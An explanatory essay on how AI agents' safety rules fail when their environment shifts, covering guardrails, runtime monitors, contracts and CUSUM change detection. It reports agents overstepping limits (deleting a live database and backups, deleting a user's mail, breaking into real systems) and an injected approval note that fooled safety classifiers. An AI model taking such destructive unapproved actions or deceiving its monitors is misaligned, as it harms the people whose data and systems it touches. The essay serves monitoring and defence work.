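# Detecting When an AI Agent's Environment Has Changed Too Much for Its Safety Rules

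## Why safety rules depend on the environment

An AI agent is a system in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or calling other programs, and uses the results to choose its next step. The definition in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) includes the condition that people check the system much less often than it acts. This matters for safety because an agent's mistake may already have moved money or deleted a database by the time anyone looks, whereas a chatbot's mistake usually has no effect until a reader acts on it.

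Organisations that deploy agents therefore set rules for them. A guardrail is the component that applies a rule. It sits outside the agent's reasoning, receives a proposed action before it takes effect, and allows it, blocks it or escalates it to a person. A monitor watches for signs that the agent's circumstances have changed. It may trigger a guardrail, but it does not stop actions itself.

The simplest rules are permission lists. In *Agentao* (2026), a software layer for running agents, a function takes the tool, its arguments, the current state of the run and the policy in force, and returns "allow", "prompt" (ask for confirmation) or "deny". Other rules are numerical limits, which cap a running total. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) describes an assistant that sends email and moves money, and must not transfer more than a fixed sum to any one recipient in a day. Software can check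 this rule exactly, as long as the clock is right. Another of Ray's rules forbids sending messages that contain personal information to recipients who are not on an approved list. Software cannot check this rule as precisely, because something has to judge what counts as personal information.

Safety classifiers, which are models trained to estimate whether an action is dangerous, make that judgment. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses one for commands that its permission lists do not settle. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions among 10,000 tool calls by the company's employees and missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions.

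The remaining option, requiring human approval, may be less safe than it sounds. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers rejected 13.6% of the clearly dangerous commands mixed in with routine requests, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so an engineer with something to lose might do better. But that is less likely to explain why testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. The rule and the commands were the same throughout, and only the reviewer's recent history differed.

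### Validity relative to conditions

Let $r$ be a rule, $e$ an environment in which the agent might work, and $H$ the harm that results over some fixed period. The rule is valid for a set of conditions $C$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_e[H \mid r] < L \quad \text{for every } e \in C,$$

where $L$ is the level of harm that the people who approved the rule were willing to accept. In words, expected harm under the rule stays below an accepted level in every environment that belongs to $C$. These are the rule's operating conditions, which engineers of automated vehicles call an operational design domain.

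The evidence for the rule does not establish whether it works outside $C$. If a company tests a rule in one data centre and then moves the agent to another, the new environment may fall outside $C$ as written even though the rule works exactly as well as before. The evidence is also incomplete inside $C$, because teams test only some of the environments and argue that the rest are similar enough.

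Safety engineers have long defined safety relative to an operating environment. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe, and the British nuclear industry has used the method formally since 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) quote the standard definition, which requires the system to be safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". They complain that safety cases for advanced AI concentrate on the decision to deploy, whereas engineers in other fields keep revising the case until the system is retired. If nobody revisits the case after deployment, it gives them no occasion to notice that the environment it assumed no longer exists. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) does, however, make scope one of the four components of a safety case, so whoever writes the case must specify the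 conditions under which the argument holds.

Mathematical guarantees also depend on the environment. Ray proves that a certain way of setting a classifier's threshold keeps the probability of an unsafe run below a chosen bound. The proof assumes that the violations used to set the threshold are exchangeable with those the agent will propose in use, meaning roughly that the two groups are statistically indistinguishable. If the agent moves to a setting with different violations, that assumption fails and the theorem no longer guarantees the bound.

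People often discover that a safety rule depends on some condition only after that condition has stopped holding. Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, told an agent running on the program OpenClaw to suggest emails for deletion and to do nothing until she said so. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that this worked for weeks in a test inbox. Yue's real inbox was much larger. By her account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, its size triggered compaction, a step in which the software condenses a long history to fit the model's working memory. The instruction was lost during compaction, and the agent started deleting mail. The rule failed partly because it existed only as text in the agent's memory, with no guardrail to enforce it. But it also depended on the inbox being small, and there is no sign that anyone had recognized this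 condition.

### A maintenance agent and its test machines

Suppose a company runs an agent that deletes files to keep several hundred computers from filling up. The agent may delete files without approval on any machine labelled "test", but must ask a person everywhere else. When the security team approved this rule, the test machines held only copies and scratch data, and a wrong deletion took an engineer at most an hour to fix. Months later, another team runs short of hardware and starts keeping live customer data on some of the test machines without relabelling them. The agent proposes the same deletions, and the guardrail still allows them because the label is the same, but a deletion could now destroy records that exist nowhere else.

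A similar incident happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, whose software serves rental businesses. A coding agent ran into a credential problem while working in a staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the live system. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, it attempted a fix with an access token that the company had intended for a limited function but that carried broad permissions. The agent deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds, and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. An important difference from the maintenance agent is that, as far as the reports show, the token's permissions had not changed; the company was wrong about them, so a monitor that looks for change would not have detected the problem.

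The change in the maintenance example can take several forms. An engineer might copy one customer's file onto a test machine to trace a bug and remove it the same afternoon. This is a single anomaly rather than a shift, because the process that decides what ends up on test machines has not changed, although a deletion while the file is there would still do damage. In a gradual drift, teams move customer workloads onto test machines one by one, and the share of those machines with live data rises from zero to a third over six months. In an abrupt shift, a migration script moves all the workloads in one night.

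The first machines to change in a gradual drift look just like anomalies. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) notes that an early observation from the new source is easy to mistake for random noise until more arrive. A change can also reverse and later return, a pattern that *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) lists as recurrent drift. For example, customer data might appear on the test machines at the end of every quarter, when reporting work peaks, and be removed a week later.

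All of this concerns the timing of a change. A separate distinction concerns its content, and the expected harm shows it most clearly when written as a sum:

$$\mathbb{E}_e[H \mid r] = \sum_x n_e(x)\, h_e(x).$$

Here $x$ is an input as the guardrail receives it (a machine's label, a folder name, the free space on the disk), $n_e(x)$ is how often that input is likely to come up during the period, and $h_e(x)$ is the average harm when the rule handles it. A covariate shift changes how often inputs occur but not the right answer for each one. A concept shift changes the right answer, or the consequences of an action, for inputs that look the same. In the notation of *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026), where $X$ stands for inputs and $y$ for the right answer, a covariate shift is a change in $P(X)$ and a concept shift is a change in $P(y \mid X)$.

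If the company adds a hundred test machines for video processing, the agent will encounter enormous media files it has rarely seen. The files are still disposable, so this is a covariate shift and the rule still works. Other covariate shifts are more harmful. Suppose a classifier misses 17% of dangerous commands, and one command in a thousand is dangerous. Then about 0.17 dangerous commands get through per thousand commands. If a new group of users raises the share of dangerous commands to one in a hundred, that number rises tenfold to 1.7, even though the classifier performs exactly as it did in testing.

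The live customer data is a concept shift, at least for a guardrail that has access only to labels and folder names. *GLOVE* (2026) creates the same situation in a simulated online shop, where the correct reading of "warm color" switches from yellow to red while the instruction and the interface stay the same. An agent can detect the change only through its reward. For the maintenance agent, the equivalent would be a complaint from a customer whose records are gone.

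However, whether an event is a covariate shift or a concept shift depends on what counts as the input. Suppose the guardrail also received the result of a scan for customer records. Moving live data onto test machines would then be a covariate shift, because inputs marked "contains customer records" would become more common, but the right response to them would still be to ask first. An extra measurement can therefore expose a change that monitoring the old inputs could never reveal.

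### What can change

A safety rule relies on much more than the contents of a disk. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the shifts that tool-using agents face into changes in users' requests, tools, the observations that come back, and the task domain as a whole. The list should also include changes in permissions, in the model itself, and in whether the agent's actions have real effects.

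- Tools can behave differently behind the same interface. Lv and colleagues took a tool that multiplied a value by 0.5 and redefined it to multiply by 0.1, changing the description to match. Agents trained to copy worked examples tended to go back to the old factor; agents trained by trial and error coped better. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave no notice at all when the reliable group of tools changed during a session, and found that some models had locked into a fixed routine within a few turns.
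- Permissions can differ from those the rule's authors had in mind. Amazon's coding agent Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes. In December 2025 it was reportedly working with an engineer who had broader permissions, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon reportedly pins the blame for AI caused outage on humans*, when it decided to delete and recreate an environment, and a 13-hour outage followed. Amazon disputes that AI was to blame, and in The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* a spokesperson attributes the event to misconfigured access controls. On either account, the usual approval rule did not protect the system under those permissions.
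- New users bring new requests. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) treats this as a covariate shift between the prompts a model saw in training and those it receives after release.
- The type of task can change even when its structure does not. Lv and colleagues moved agents from looking up addresses to registering patients, both of which involve searching, selecting and confirming, and the agents trained on worked examples lost a good deal of accuracy.
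- The data an agent or its guardrail reads can change. Ray added a 16-token note claiming an administrator's prior approval to the text that safety classifiers saw. For 8 of 11 classifiers, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points.
- The provider can replace the underlying model. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that a company's own change control would not register such a release. Its monitor could go on comparing the agent with a baseline from the superseded model, and produce either spurious alarms or a false sense of coverage.
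- Actions can begin to have real effects. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) proposes separate rules for robots in simulation, with relaxed force limits and no human approval, and for robots that share a space with people, with restricted zones and approval for certain actions. Such a scheme works only if the system has the right profile loaded, and in several cybersecurity tests in 2026 models broke into real systems after their testers had told them that everything was simulated.

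The agent itself causes some of these changes. If the maintenance agent always keeps space free on the test machines, a team that needs somewhere to put customer data may start using them. The agent will then have helped make its own rule unsafe, even if every deletion it made was correct. *Performative Prediction* (2020) analyses the general effect for predictive models: decisions based on a prediction alter the outcomes, and anyone who ignores this sees what looks like an ordinary distribution shift. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) writes the data a model meets after deployment as $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, a function of the model's own parameters $\theta$. This effect complicates the choice of reference data, the observations from accepted conditions that a monitor compares with new ones, because data from before deployment don't include the agent's effects on its environment.

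Guardrails also influence how an agent behaves. Ray ran an agent with and without a guardrail on 389 tasks that included outside text meant to hijack it. With a strict guardrail, 34 attacks succeeded only in the run without it, and 5 succeeded only in the run with it. For a more permissive guardrail, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ordinary variation between runs may account for some of these results, but Ray plausibly explains that a blocked agent tries something else, which can be worse. A change can also spread within a run. Lv and colleagues stress that an odd observation at one step enters the agent's history and influences every later decision.

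### False alarms, delay and three questions

A monitor gives a false alarm when it signals a shift but no shift of the kind it tests for has occurred. An alarm about the new video files would be correct if the monitor tests for any change in inputs, but false if it tests only for harmful shifts, which push the risk above the accepted level. Detection delay is the time, or the number of actions, between a shift and the alarm.

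Reducing false alarms usually delays detection, because the monitor has to wait for more evidence. If it needs evidence from fifty deletions before it raises an alarm, the agent carries out fifty deletions under a rule that may no longer hold. At PocketOS, one deletion was enough to cause the damage. Faster detection usually means more false alarms. A monitor that checks 400 machines every hour, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm at each check, will raise about ten false alarms a day, and the people who receive them will probably grow as careless as the testers who had clicked through fifty prompts.

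There are three questions to answer while the agent is running: has something changed, does the change break the rule, and what should happen next? Each requires different information. Suppose the test machines start to fill up faster than they used to. Reference data on disk usage can show this, but not whether the cause is longer log files, which the rule can safely delete, or customer records, which it can't. Choosing a response requires knowing how much harm each option would do. Pausing deletions on the dozen affected machines would do little, but pausing them across the whole fleet would let disks fill until services fail.

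## Checking a rule's operating conditions directly

The simplest way to find out whether a rule's operating conditions still hold is to write them down and test each one, before the agent starts work and again while it runs. The maintenance agent's rule depended on test machines holding nothing irreplaceable. A program that tested this condition before every deletion would have stopped the agent at the first machine with live customer data. A single failed test is enough, so this method doesn't require statistics or waiting for a pattern to emerge.

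### Contracts and operational design domains

Engineers of automated vehicles write such lists routinely. They call the listed conditions an operational design domain, a term from the driving automation standard SAE J3016. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) explains it as the set of conditions in which an automated driving system should operate safely, such as certain places, weather and times of day. The European aviation regulator has adopted the same idea for machine-learning components in aircraft. Designers make no promise about how well a vehicle works outside its domain, though it is not necessarily in danger there.

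In an assume-guarantee contract, the rule guarantees an outcome $G$ if the listed conditions $A$ hold. For the maintenance agent, $A$ might be "machines labelled 'test' hold only copies and scratch data", and $G$ might be "an engineer loses at most an hour to a wrong deletion". If $A$ is false, $G$ may or may not hold. The agent might still do no damage for months if the files it deletes happen to be worthless. Monitoring $A$ is useful because $A$ can fail well before any damage occurs, whereas $G$ fails only after a deletion has destroyed something.

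### ModelPlex: testing a proof's assumptions

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) uses mathematical proof to apply this idea to software-controlled machines, such as robots and trains. The paper illustrates the method with a water tank that holds $x$ litres and must never hold more than $m$. A controller sets the flow $f$, in litres per second, and acts again within $\varepsilon$ seconds.

The method starts with a model of the tank and a proof about that model. In the model, the amount of water changes by exactly $f$ litres each second, and the controller may choose only flows that satisfy

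$$-1 \le f \le \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon}.$$

The lower limit is the most the drain can carry. The upper limit keeps the controller from adding more than the remaining space, $m-x$, even if it waits the full $\varepsilon$ seconds. A theorem prover, a program that constructs and checks proofs, then shows that a tank never overflows if it starts at a safe level and behaves like the model.

A real tank may behave differently, for example because a valve sticks, so the prover also derives a monitor. It tries to show that the model could have led from any measurement to the next. The attempt fails, since many pairs of measurements are impossible in the model, and the conditions that remain unproved are the ones to test while the tank runs. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which applies the method to self-driving cars, describes this as finishing the proof at run time with measured values. For the tank,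 the main condition is

$$x^+ = x + f\,t, \qquad 0 \le t \le \varepsilon,$$

where $x^+$ is the new measurement and $t$ is the time since the last one.

Suppose the tank can hold 100 litres, now holds 98, and its controller acts every 4 seconds. The flow may be at most $(100-98)/4 = 0.5$ litres per second. If the controller proposes 0.8, the monitor rejects the command before it reaches the valve. If the controller proposes 0.25, the monitor allows it, and the model predicts that the tank will hold $98 + 0.25 \times 4 = 99$ litres. But the sensor then reads 99.6. The tank is still below its limit, but the extra 0.6 litres came from a source outside the model, so the proof no longer covers this tank. A fallback then takes over, for instance by opening the drain.

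Without the fallback, the controller could obey the rule and still cause an overflow. The highest permitted flow is now $(100-99.6)/4 = 0.1$, which adds 0.4 litres over the next 4 seconds. The unexplained inflow adds another 0.6, bringing the total to 100.6 litres. A monitor that only compared the level with the limit would raise its alarm after the water had spilled.

Real sensors are never exact, so the equation has to allow some slack. With 0.7 litres of slack, the reading of 99.6 would pass. Mitsch and Platzer add the expected noise to the model and prove safety again. A large deviation could still cause an overflow between two measurements, so they also add a monitor that checks, before each action, whether any deviation up to a stated size could make the next state unsafe. No guarantee is possible without some bound on how wrong the model can be.

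ModelPlex suits AI agents in one respect, which is that its monitor checks what the controller does, so nobody has to verify how the controller decides. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes using it around controllers that learned by trial and error. The model that the monitor relies on is harder to transfer, because a water tank obeys a simple equation, but nobody has an equation for what colleagues will store on a test machine.

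### Contracts for language-model agents

In May 2026, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, proposed a version for language-model agents. They argue that an agent needs three layers of checks, because the information for each becomes available at a different time:

- The user layer examines a plan before the agent has observed its surroundings, and compares it with the user's intent, the user's authority and the organisation's policies.
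- The operational layer estimates the current state of the world and decides whether it belongs to a certified set of states, which is the agent's operational design domain. Besides physical conditions, this set covers who has authority and what social rules apply.
- The functional layer supervises each action while it is under way.

Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. In their example, a care-home robot must visit three residents. The user layer rejects any plan that would disturb residents during rest hours. The operational layer blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is going on, and lets the robot travel through a dim corridor at reduced speed. The functional layer halts the robot when someone steps in front of it.

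If the three layers hold with probabilities $p_U$, $p_O$ and $p_F$, the whole system is safe with probability at least $p_U + p_O + p_F - 2$, regardless of how their failures are related. For example, if each layer holds with probability 98%, this lower bound is 94%.

The proposal is an argument with illustrative numbers, and nobody has yet shown that the architecture makes agents safer. "Structurally required" also seems too strong if it means three separate components. Some checks must wait for information, but one guardrail could run them at three different times. Bensalem and colleagues reply that such a guardrail would still contain the three stages. That is fair, but then the disagreement is mostly about whether to put the stages in one component or three.

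They acknowledge a more serious gap in how to handle a shift. In a classical contract, any violation of $A$, however small, cancels the guarantee. They would prefer a guarantee that weakens in proportion to the violation, but that requires a measure of how far a situation is from the assumed ones, and no adequate measure exists yet for the plans that language models write. The folder names "customer_test" and "customer_latest" differ by two letters, but deleting one may be routine and deleting the other a disaster. Developers must also re-estimate all the probabilities whenever they replace the underlying model.

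### Five conditions for the maintenance agent

A contract can help the maintenance agent even without probabilities. The agent's security team could replace the assumption "test machines hold nothing irreplaceable" with conditions that a program can check.

| Condition | Test | Shifts it catches | Shifts it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine holds no customer records | Scan the disk just before deleting | Live data arriving under an unchanged label | Records in a format the scanner does not recognise |
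| The machine cannot reach live systems | Try to connect to the live database and the internet | A test machine that starts serving customers | Customer files that someone copies in by hand |
| The model and the deletion tool are the approved versions | Compare version numbers and file fingerprints | A new model from the provider; an updated tool | A remote service that changes behind the same version number |
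| The agent's credentials cover only the listed machines | Query the access-control system | Permissions that someone has widened | New contents on a listed machine |
| A recent backup exists where the agent cannot delete it | Restore a sample file | Any change that leaves data without a usable copy | Harm other than lost data, such as an outage |

The network test would probably also have exposed the unnoticed internet connection in the 2026 cybersecurity tests. The credentials test would have helped at PocketOS, even though the token's permissions had never changed, because a direct test compares the environment's current state with a written condition rather than with its past state. For the same reason, the scan catches a single customer file that an engineer leaves on a machine for one afternoon.

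The hundred new video machines could pass all five tests, as they should. But the tests would miss some harmful covariate shifts. For example, every condition in the table could still hold if dangerous commands became ten times as common.

A scan can also go out of date. If the scan runs each morning and a migration script moves customer data at noon, the agent can delete that data in the afternoon while the morning's scan still counts as valid. ModelPlex makes the maximum interval $\varepsilon$ part of the proof and checks that the real interval stays below it. The maintenance agent needs an equivalent check, such as refusing any scan older than a minute.

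### Leaving the conditions to the model

A company could instead write the conditions into the agent's instructions and rely on the model to respect them. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested whether models keep to a scope that they know only from a written description. They created 21 agents with narrow purposes, such as helping bank customers, by giving a model a role, lists of allowed and forbidden behaviour, and sample refusals. Each agent received 50 questions within its scope and 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects. The researchers also had a model rewrite the exam questions to look like requests within the agent's scope, while keeping the actual question the same. The English results varied enormously:

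| Model | Accepted in-scope questions | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised off-topic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

These models are at least a year old, and current ones may well do better. A reminder also helped some of them. When Lei and colleagues added a sentence after each question telling the model to focus on its original instructions, Llama-3.3 refused 85% of the disguised questions instead of 4%. So it could often recognise the limits of its scope, but without the reminder it overlooked them when a question looked familiar. One lapse also made others more likely. After a Llama-3.3 agent for personnel questions had accepted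 one disguised request, its refusal rate for others fell from 69% to 3%.

Exam questions are harmless, so a model might keep to its scope more carefully when the stakes are higher. But the benchmark is also easier than the maintenance agent's problem, because every off-topic question differs in content from an in-scope one, while the agent's task reads exactly the same before and after customer data arrives. A perfect score would not show that a model can notice that kind of shift.

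*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that use tools in airline booking, medical records and cars. In 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the model and the test, agents given the rules only in their instructions broke rules that ordinary code could have enforced. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 reduced the figure for airline bookings from 52% to 20%, which is still far too high for refunds or prescriptions.

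Their alternative is the symbolic guardrail, which enforces a rule in program code without relying on a model's judgment. Most of these guardrails are precondition checks, which test whether a tool call is allowed before the tool runs. For example, one check confirms that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The original cancellation tool received only a ticket number, so Hong and colleagues had to add the customer's identity as an input before they could write the check.

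Hong and colleagues judged 93 of the 126 requirements across the three settings (74%) enforceable in this way, and 95% of those needed only simple checks. Violations of the rules they implemented fell to zero, as the design guarantees. The agents completed at least as many tasks as before, and the in-car assistant's success rate rose from 59% to 72%. The researchers suggest that a blocked agent reads the error message and finds a permitted way to finish.

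This looks more encouraging than Ray's finding that a blocked agent may try something worse. The results may differ because Hong's agents had only a few tools, with checks on the alternatives too. But zero violations means only that the agents followed the rules as written. The maintenance agent's guardrail also recorded no violations when it allowed deletions on every machine labelled "test".

### Objections to direct checks

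**Nobody can list every assumption.** In Platzer's example, a ball dropped from height $H$ is certain never to bounce higher than $H$ only if it starts at rest, gravity pulls it down, and it does not gain speed when it bounces. These assumptions are easy to miss, but an attempt at a formal proof fails until someone adds them. Agents' rules rarely come with proofs, so a rule like Yue's could depend on the size of an inbox without anyone realising.

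Teams can search for assumptions more systematically through hazard analysis, which works backwards from possible harms to the conditions that would prevent them. But when Hong and colleagues ran an automated version for the medical-records agent, it produced 5,138 candidate requirements, and they had to work with a small sample. Someone still has to decide which requirements matter. I expect conditions on consequences to give the most protection for the effort, because the backup test protects against lost data even when nobody foresaw the cause.

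**Some conditions are hard to measure.** Dario and colleagues tested a direct monitor on software that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The operational design domain required clear daylight and no fog or rain, but the images came without weather data, so the monitor could check only the aircraft's position and orientation. The software made errors on 20.2% of 2,212 images. The monitor caught errors on 4.6% of all images and rejected another 15.9% that the software had handled correctly. The software was therefore wrong on about 22% of the images the monitor rejected and about 20% of those it accepted, so the monitor's checks hardly predicted errors. When the researchers added heavy artificial fog, the error rate rose to 29%, but the monitor could not have detected the change because the position data stayed the same.

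The obvious remedy is better measurement, and *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems that sensors can observe only in part. When a condition cannot be measured, a guardrail can treat it as failed. Hong and colleagues did this in their evaluation, counting a run as unsafe when the agent could not supply the information a check required. For the maintenance agent, this would mean asking a person about any disk the scanner cannot read, which would interrupt people more often.

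**A check can give the wrong result if its data is wrong or out of date.** If an airline's database is slow to record that a flight has departed, a guardrail that relies on it will approve the cancellation. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) discusses a similar problem in perception software, which has no access to the right answer while it runs. The paper suggests comparing the software's output with other sensors, known physical laws, or its own output over time.

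The maintenance agent can use the same approach. The disk scan is a second source that does not depend on the label. Its team could also borrow the form of the water-tank equation. Let $s$ be the free space on a disk, $d$ the amount the agent deletes, and $w$ the fastest rate at which a test machine should write new data. After $t$ hours, the free space $s^+$ should satisfy

$$s^+ \ge s + d - w\,t.$$

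If a disk has 100 GB free, the agent deletes 30 GB, and $w$ is 5 GB per hour, then at least 110 GB should be free four hours later. If only 60 GB is free, something is writing more than three times as fast as expected when the rule was written. It might be a live database or just a runaway log file, but either way the label "test" is no longer enough to show that deleting data is safe.

**Some agents have no clear boundary.** Cheng and colleagues note that developers of complex autonomous systems often leave the operational design domain partly unwritten, so only the data they collected indicates its limits. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents. Five of the 25 benchmarks for narrow agents stated checkable rules that applied across tasks, and none of the 55 for general-purpose agents did.

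Their answer is to use narrow agents where mistakes would be serious. Explicit rules can still help broader agents. Bensalem and colleagues cite AgentSpec, a small language for writing such rules, which prevented unsafe executions by coding agents in over 90% of cases. The maintenance agent is an easy case because it has one destructive tool and a few hundred machines. For an assistant that can browse the web and run any command, developers could at least write preconditions for the actions that are hardest to undo.

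## Change points: detecting a lasting change in a stream of observations

Direct checks cover only the conditions somebody thought to write down. A monitor can cover some of the others by watching a stream of observations the agent already produces, such as error messages or running times. It raises an alarm when the process behind those observations seems to have changed, so nobody has to know in advance which condition will fail. The drawback is detection delay, because the agent keeps acting while evidence accumulates.

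The maintenance agent's permission errors are a suitable stream. The operating system returns one whenever the agent tries to delete a file it has no right to delete. Suppose this happens in 2% of the agent's actions on ordinary test machines. Teams tend to restrict access to live customer data, so the share might be 6% on machines that store it. A single error doesn't show that the environment has changed, since errors also occur on test machines. The difficulty is deciding how many errors are enough to indicate a change.

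### Page's cumulative sum

The statistician E. S. Page published the classic method, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), in 1954. It gives each observation $x$ the score $\ln(f_1(x)/f_0(x))$, where $f_0(x)$ and $f_1(x)$ are the observation's probabilities in the old and new regimes. The score is positive when the observation is more likely in the new regime. A permission error scores $\ln(0.06/0.02) = 1.10$, and an action without one scores $\ln(0.94/0.98) = -0.042$. The scores average $-0.019$ per action in the old regime and $+0.027$ in the new one, so their running total tends to fall before the change and rise after it.

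If engineers knew that the change came at observation $k$, they could simply add up the scores from $k$ onwards. They don't, so CUSUM takes the largest total over all possible starting points, or zero if every total is negative, as Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain:

$$S_t = \max\Big(0,\ \max_{1 \le k \le t}\ \sum_{i=k}^{t} \log\frac{f_1(x_i)}{f_0(x_i)}\Big).$$

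Every total that ends at observation $t$ consists of the latest score plus a total that ended at $t-1$, or plus nothing if $k = t$. The monitor can therefore discard the history and update a single number:

$$S_t = \max\Big(0,\ S_{t-1} + \log\frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)}\Big), \qquad S_0 = 0.$$

It raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. Without the zero in the formula, a long quiet period would push the sum far below zero, and evidence of a later change would first have to bring it back up. For the maintenance agent, one error raises the sum by 1.10, and about 26 actions without an error bring it back down. The sum therefore usually returns to zero if errors occur once in fifty actions, but climbs if they occur once in seventeen.

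Xie and colleagues illustrate how the threshold trades delay against false alarms. They simulated 500 observations with an average of 0 and then raised the average to 0.1, a tenth of the standard deviation, which is too small to see on a graph. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raised its alarm 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would have detected the change sooner but also raised a false alarm at observation 112.

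### How fast detection can be

Gary Lorden, a statistician at Caltech, worked out in 1971 how well any such method can do. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, trace much of Lorden's early work on change points to collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Lorden fixed $\gamma$, the average number of observations before a false alarm, and measured the average delay in the worst case, over all possible moments of change and all possible histories before it. For large $\gamma$, the smallest achievable delay is about

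$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln \gamma}{D(f_1 \,\|\, f_0)}, \qquad D(f_1 \,\|\, f_0) = \sum_x f_1(x) \log\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}.$$

The denominator, $D$, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average score per observation after the change. CUSUM attains this delay with the threshold $h = \ln\gamma$. The sum must then rise by $\ln\gamma$, and it gains an average of $D$ at each step. Lorden's proof covered the limit of very rare false alarms. Moustakides in 1986 and Ritov in 1990 strengthened it, according to *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (2020), and Xie and colleagues add that a slightly modified CUSUM is exactly optimal at every false-alarm rate.

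Suppose the maintenance team tolerates one false alarm per 10,000 actions. For a rise from 2% to 6%, the divergence is

$$0.06 \ln\frac{0.06}{0.02} + 0.94 \ln\frac{0.94}{0.98} = 0.0267,$$

and the delay is $\ln(10{,}000)/0.0267$, or about 344 actions. In that time the agent meets about 21 permission errors, where the old regime would have produced 7. The delay depends heavily on the size of the change:

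| Share of errors rises from 2% to | Divergence | Average delay in actions |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.0022 | 4,158 |
| 6% | 0.0267 | 344 |
| 10% | 0.0843 | 109 |
| 20% | 0.298 | 31 |
| 50% | 1.273 | 7 |

The tolerated rate of false alarms affects the delay less, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the average number of actions between false alarms. If the team tolerated only one false alarm in a million actions instead of one in 10,000, the delay for a rise to 6% would grow from 344 actions to about 517. The threshold $\ln 10{,}000$ is also higher than necessary. By a rough calculation, it would produce a false alarm at most once in half a million actions. A threshold tuned by simulation to produce one in 10,000 would cut the delay to about 160 actions.

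Even 160 actions is a long delay for an agent that deletes files. Suppose one deletion in 200 on the changed machines destroys a record that exists nowhere else. The agent would then destroy 1.7 such records, on average, during a delay of 344 deletions. If the share of errors jumped to 50%, the expected loss before the alarm would fall to 0.035 records. But PocketOS lost its database to the first deletion, and no choice of threshold could have prevented that, because the deletion was over before there was a stream of evidence to test. CUSUM limits how long an agent works in a bad regime. For irreversible actions, a team needs to check each one beforehand or make it reversible for longer than the detection delay. The maintenance agent could move files to a holding area and erase them only after another 1,000 actions, so that most alarms would come while the files were still recoverable.

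Gradual change is harder to detect. Suppose customer data spreads until a third of the test machines hold it, and the agent divides its work evenly among all of them. The fleet-wide share of errors then rises slowly from 2% to 3.3%. But the sum in a CUSUM designed to detect a rise to 6% increases on average only when the share exceeds about 3.7%. After six months of drift, the sum would still be falling on average, even though more than a hundred machines held live data.

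However, the drift is gradual only across the fleet as a whole. Each machine changes abruptly on the day customer data arrives, so a separate CUSUM for each machine would have to detect a jump from 2% to 6%, which is easier. But the 344 actions would then all have to come from that machine, which would take more than two weeks at twenty actions a day.

The calculations also assume that observations are independent within a regime, but an agent's observations rarely are. If the agent retries one locked folder nine times, the sum rises by 9.9 and crosses the threshold of 9.2, although nothing has changed. If errors were independent and occurred at a 2% rate, nine in a row would be almost impossible. The team could count each folder once, or replace $f_0$ and $f_1$ with probabilities that take the preceding observations into account. Xie and colleagues report that CUSUM remains close to optimal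 after this replacement, under fairly general conditions. But the replacement requires a model of how one observation leads to the next, such as the hidden Markov models used in finance.

### When nobody knows the new regime

CUSUM requires a specific $f_1$, and every row of the table uses the correct one. If the team designs its monitor for 6% and the share jumps to 50%, the alarm takes about 17 actions instead of 7. The opposite mistake is much worse. If the monitor is designed for 50%, its statistic falls on average at any share below 17%, so it might run for a very long time without detecting a rise to 6%. Designing for the smallest change that matters is therefore sensible, even though it makes detection of large changes slightly slower. Xie and colleagues describe two more flexible versions, which compare the old regime with a family of new ones and use either the best-fitting member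 or a weighted average. These versions generally need to re-examine past observations at every step, so engineers may restrict them to a recent window.

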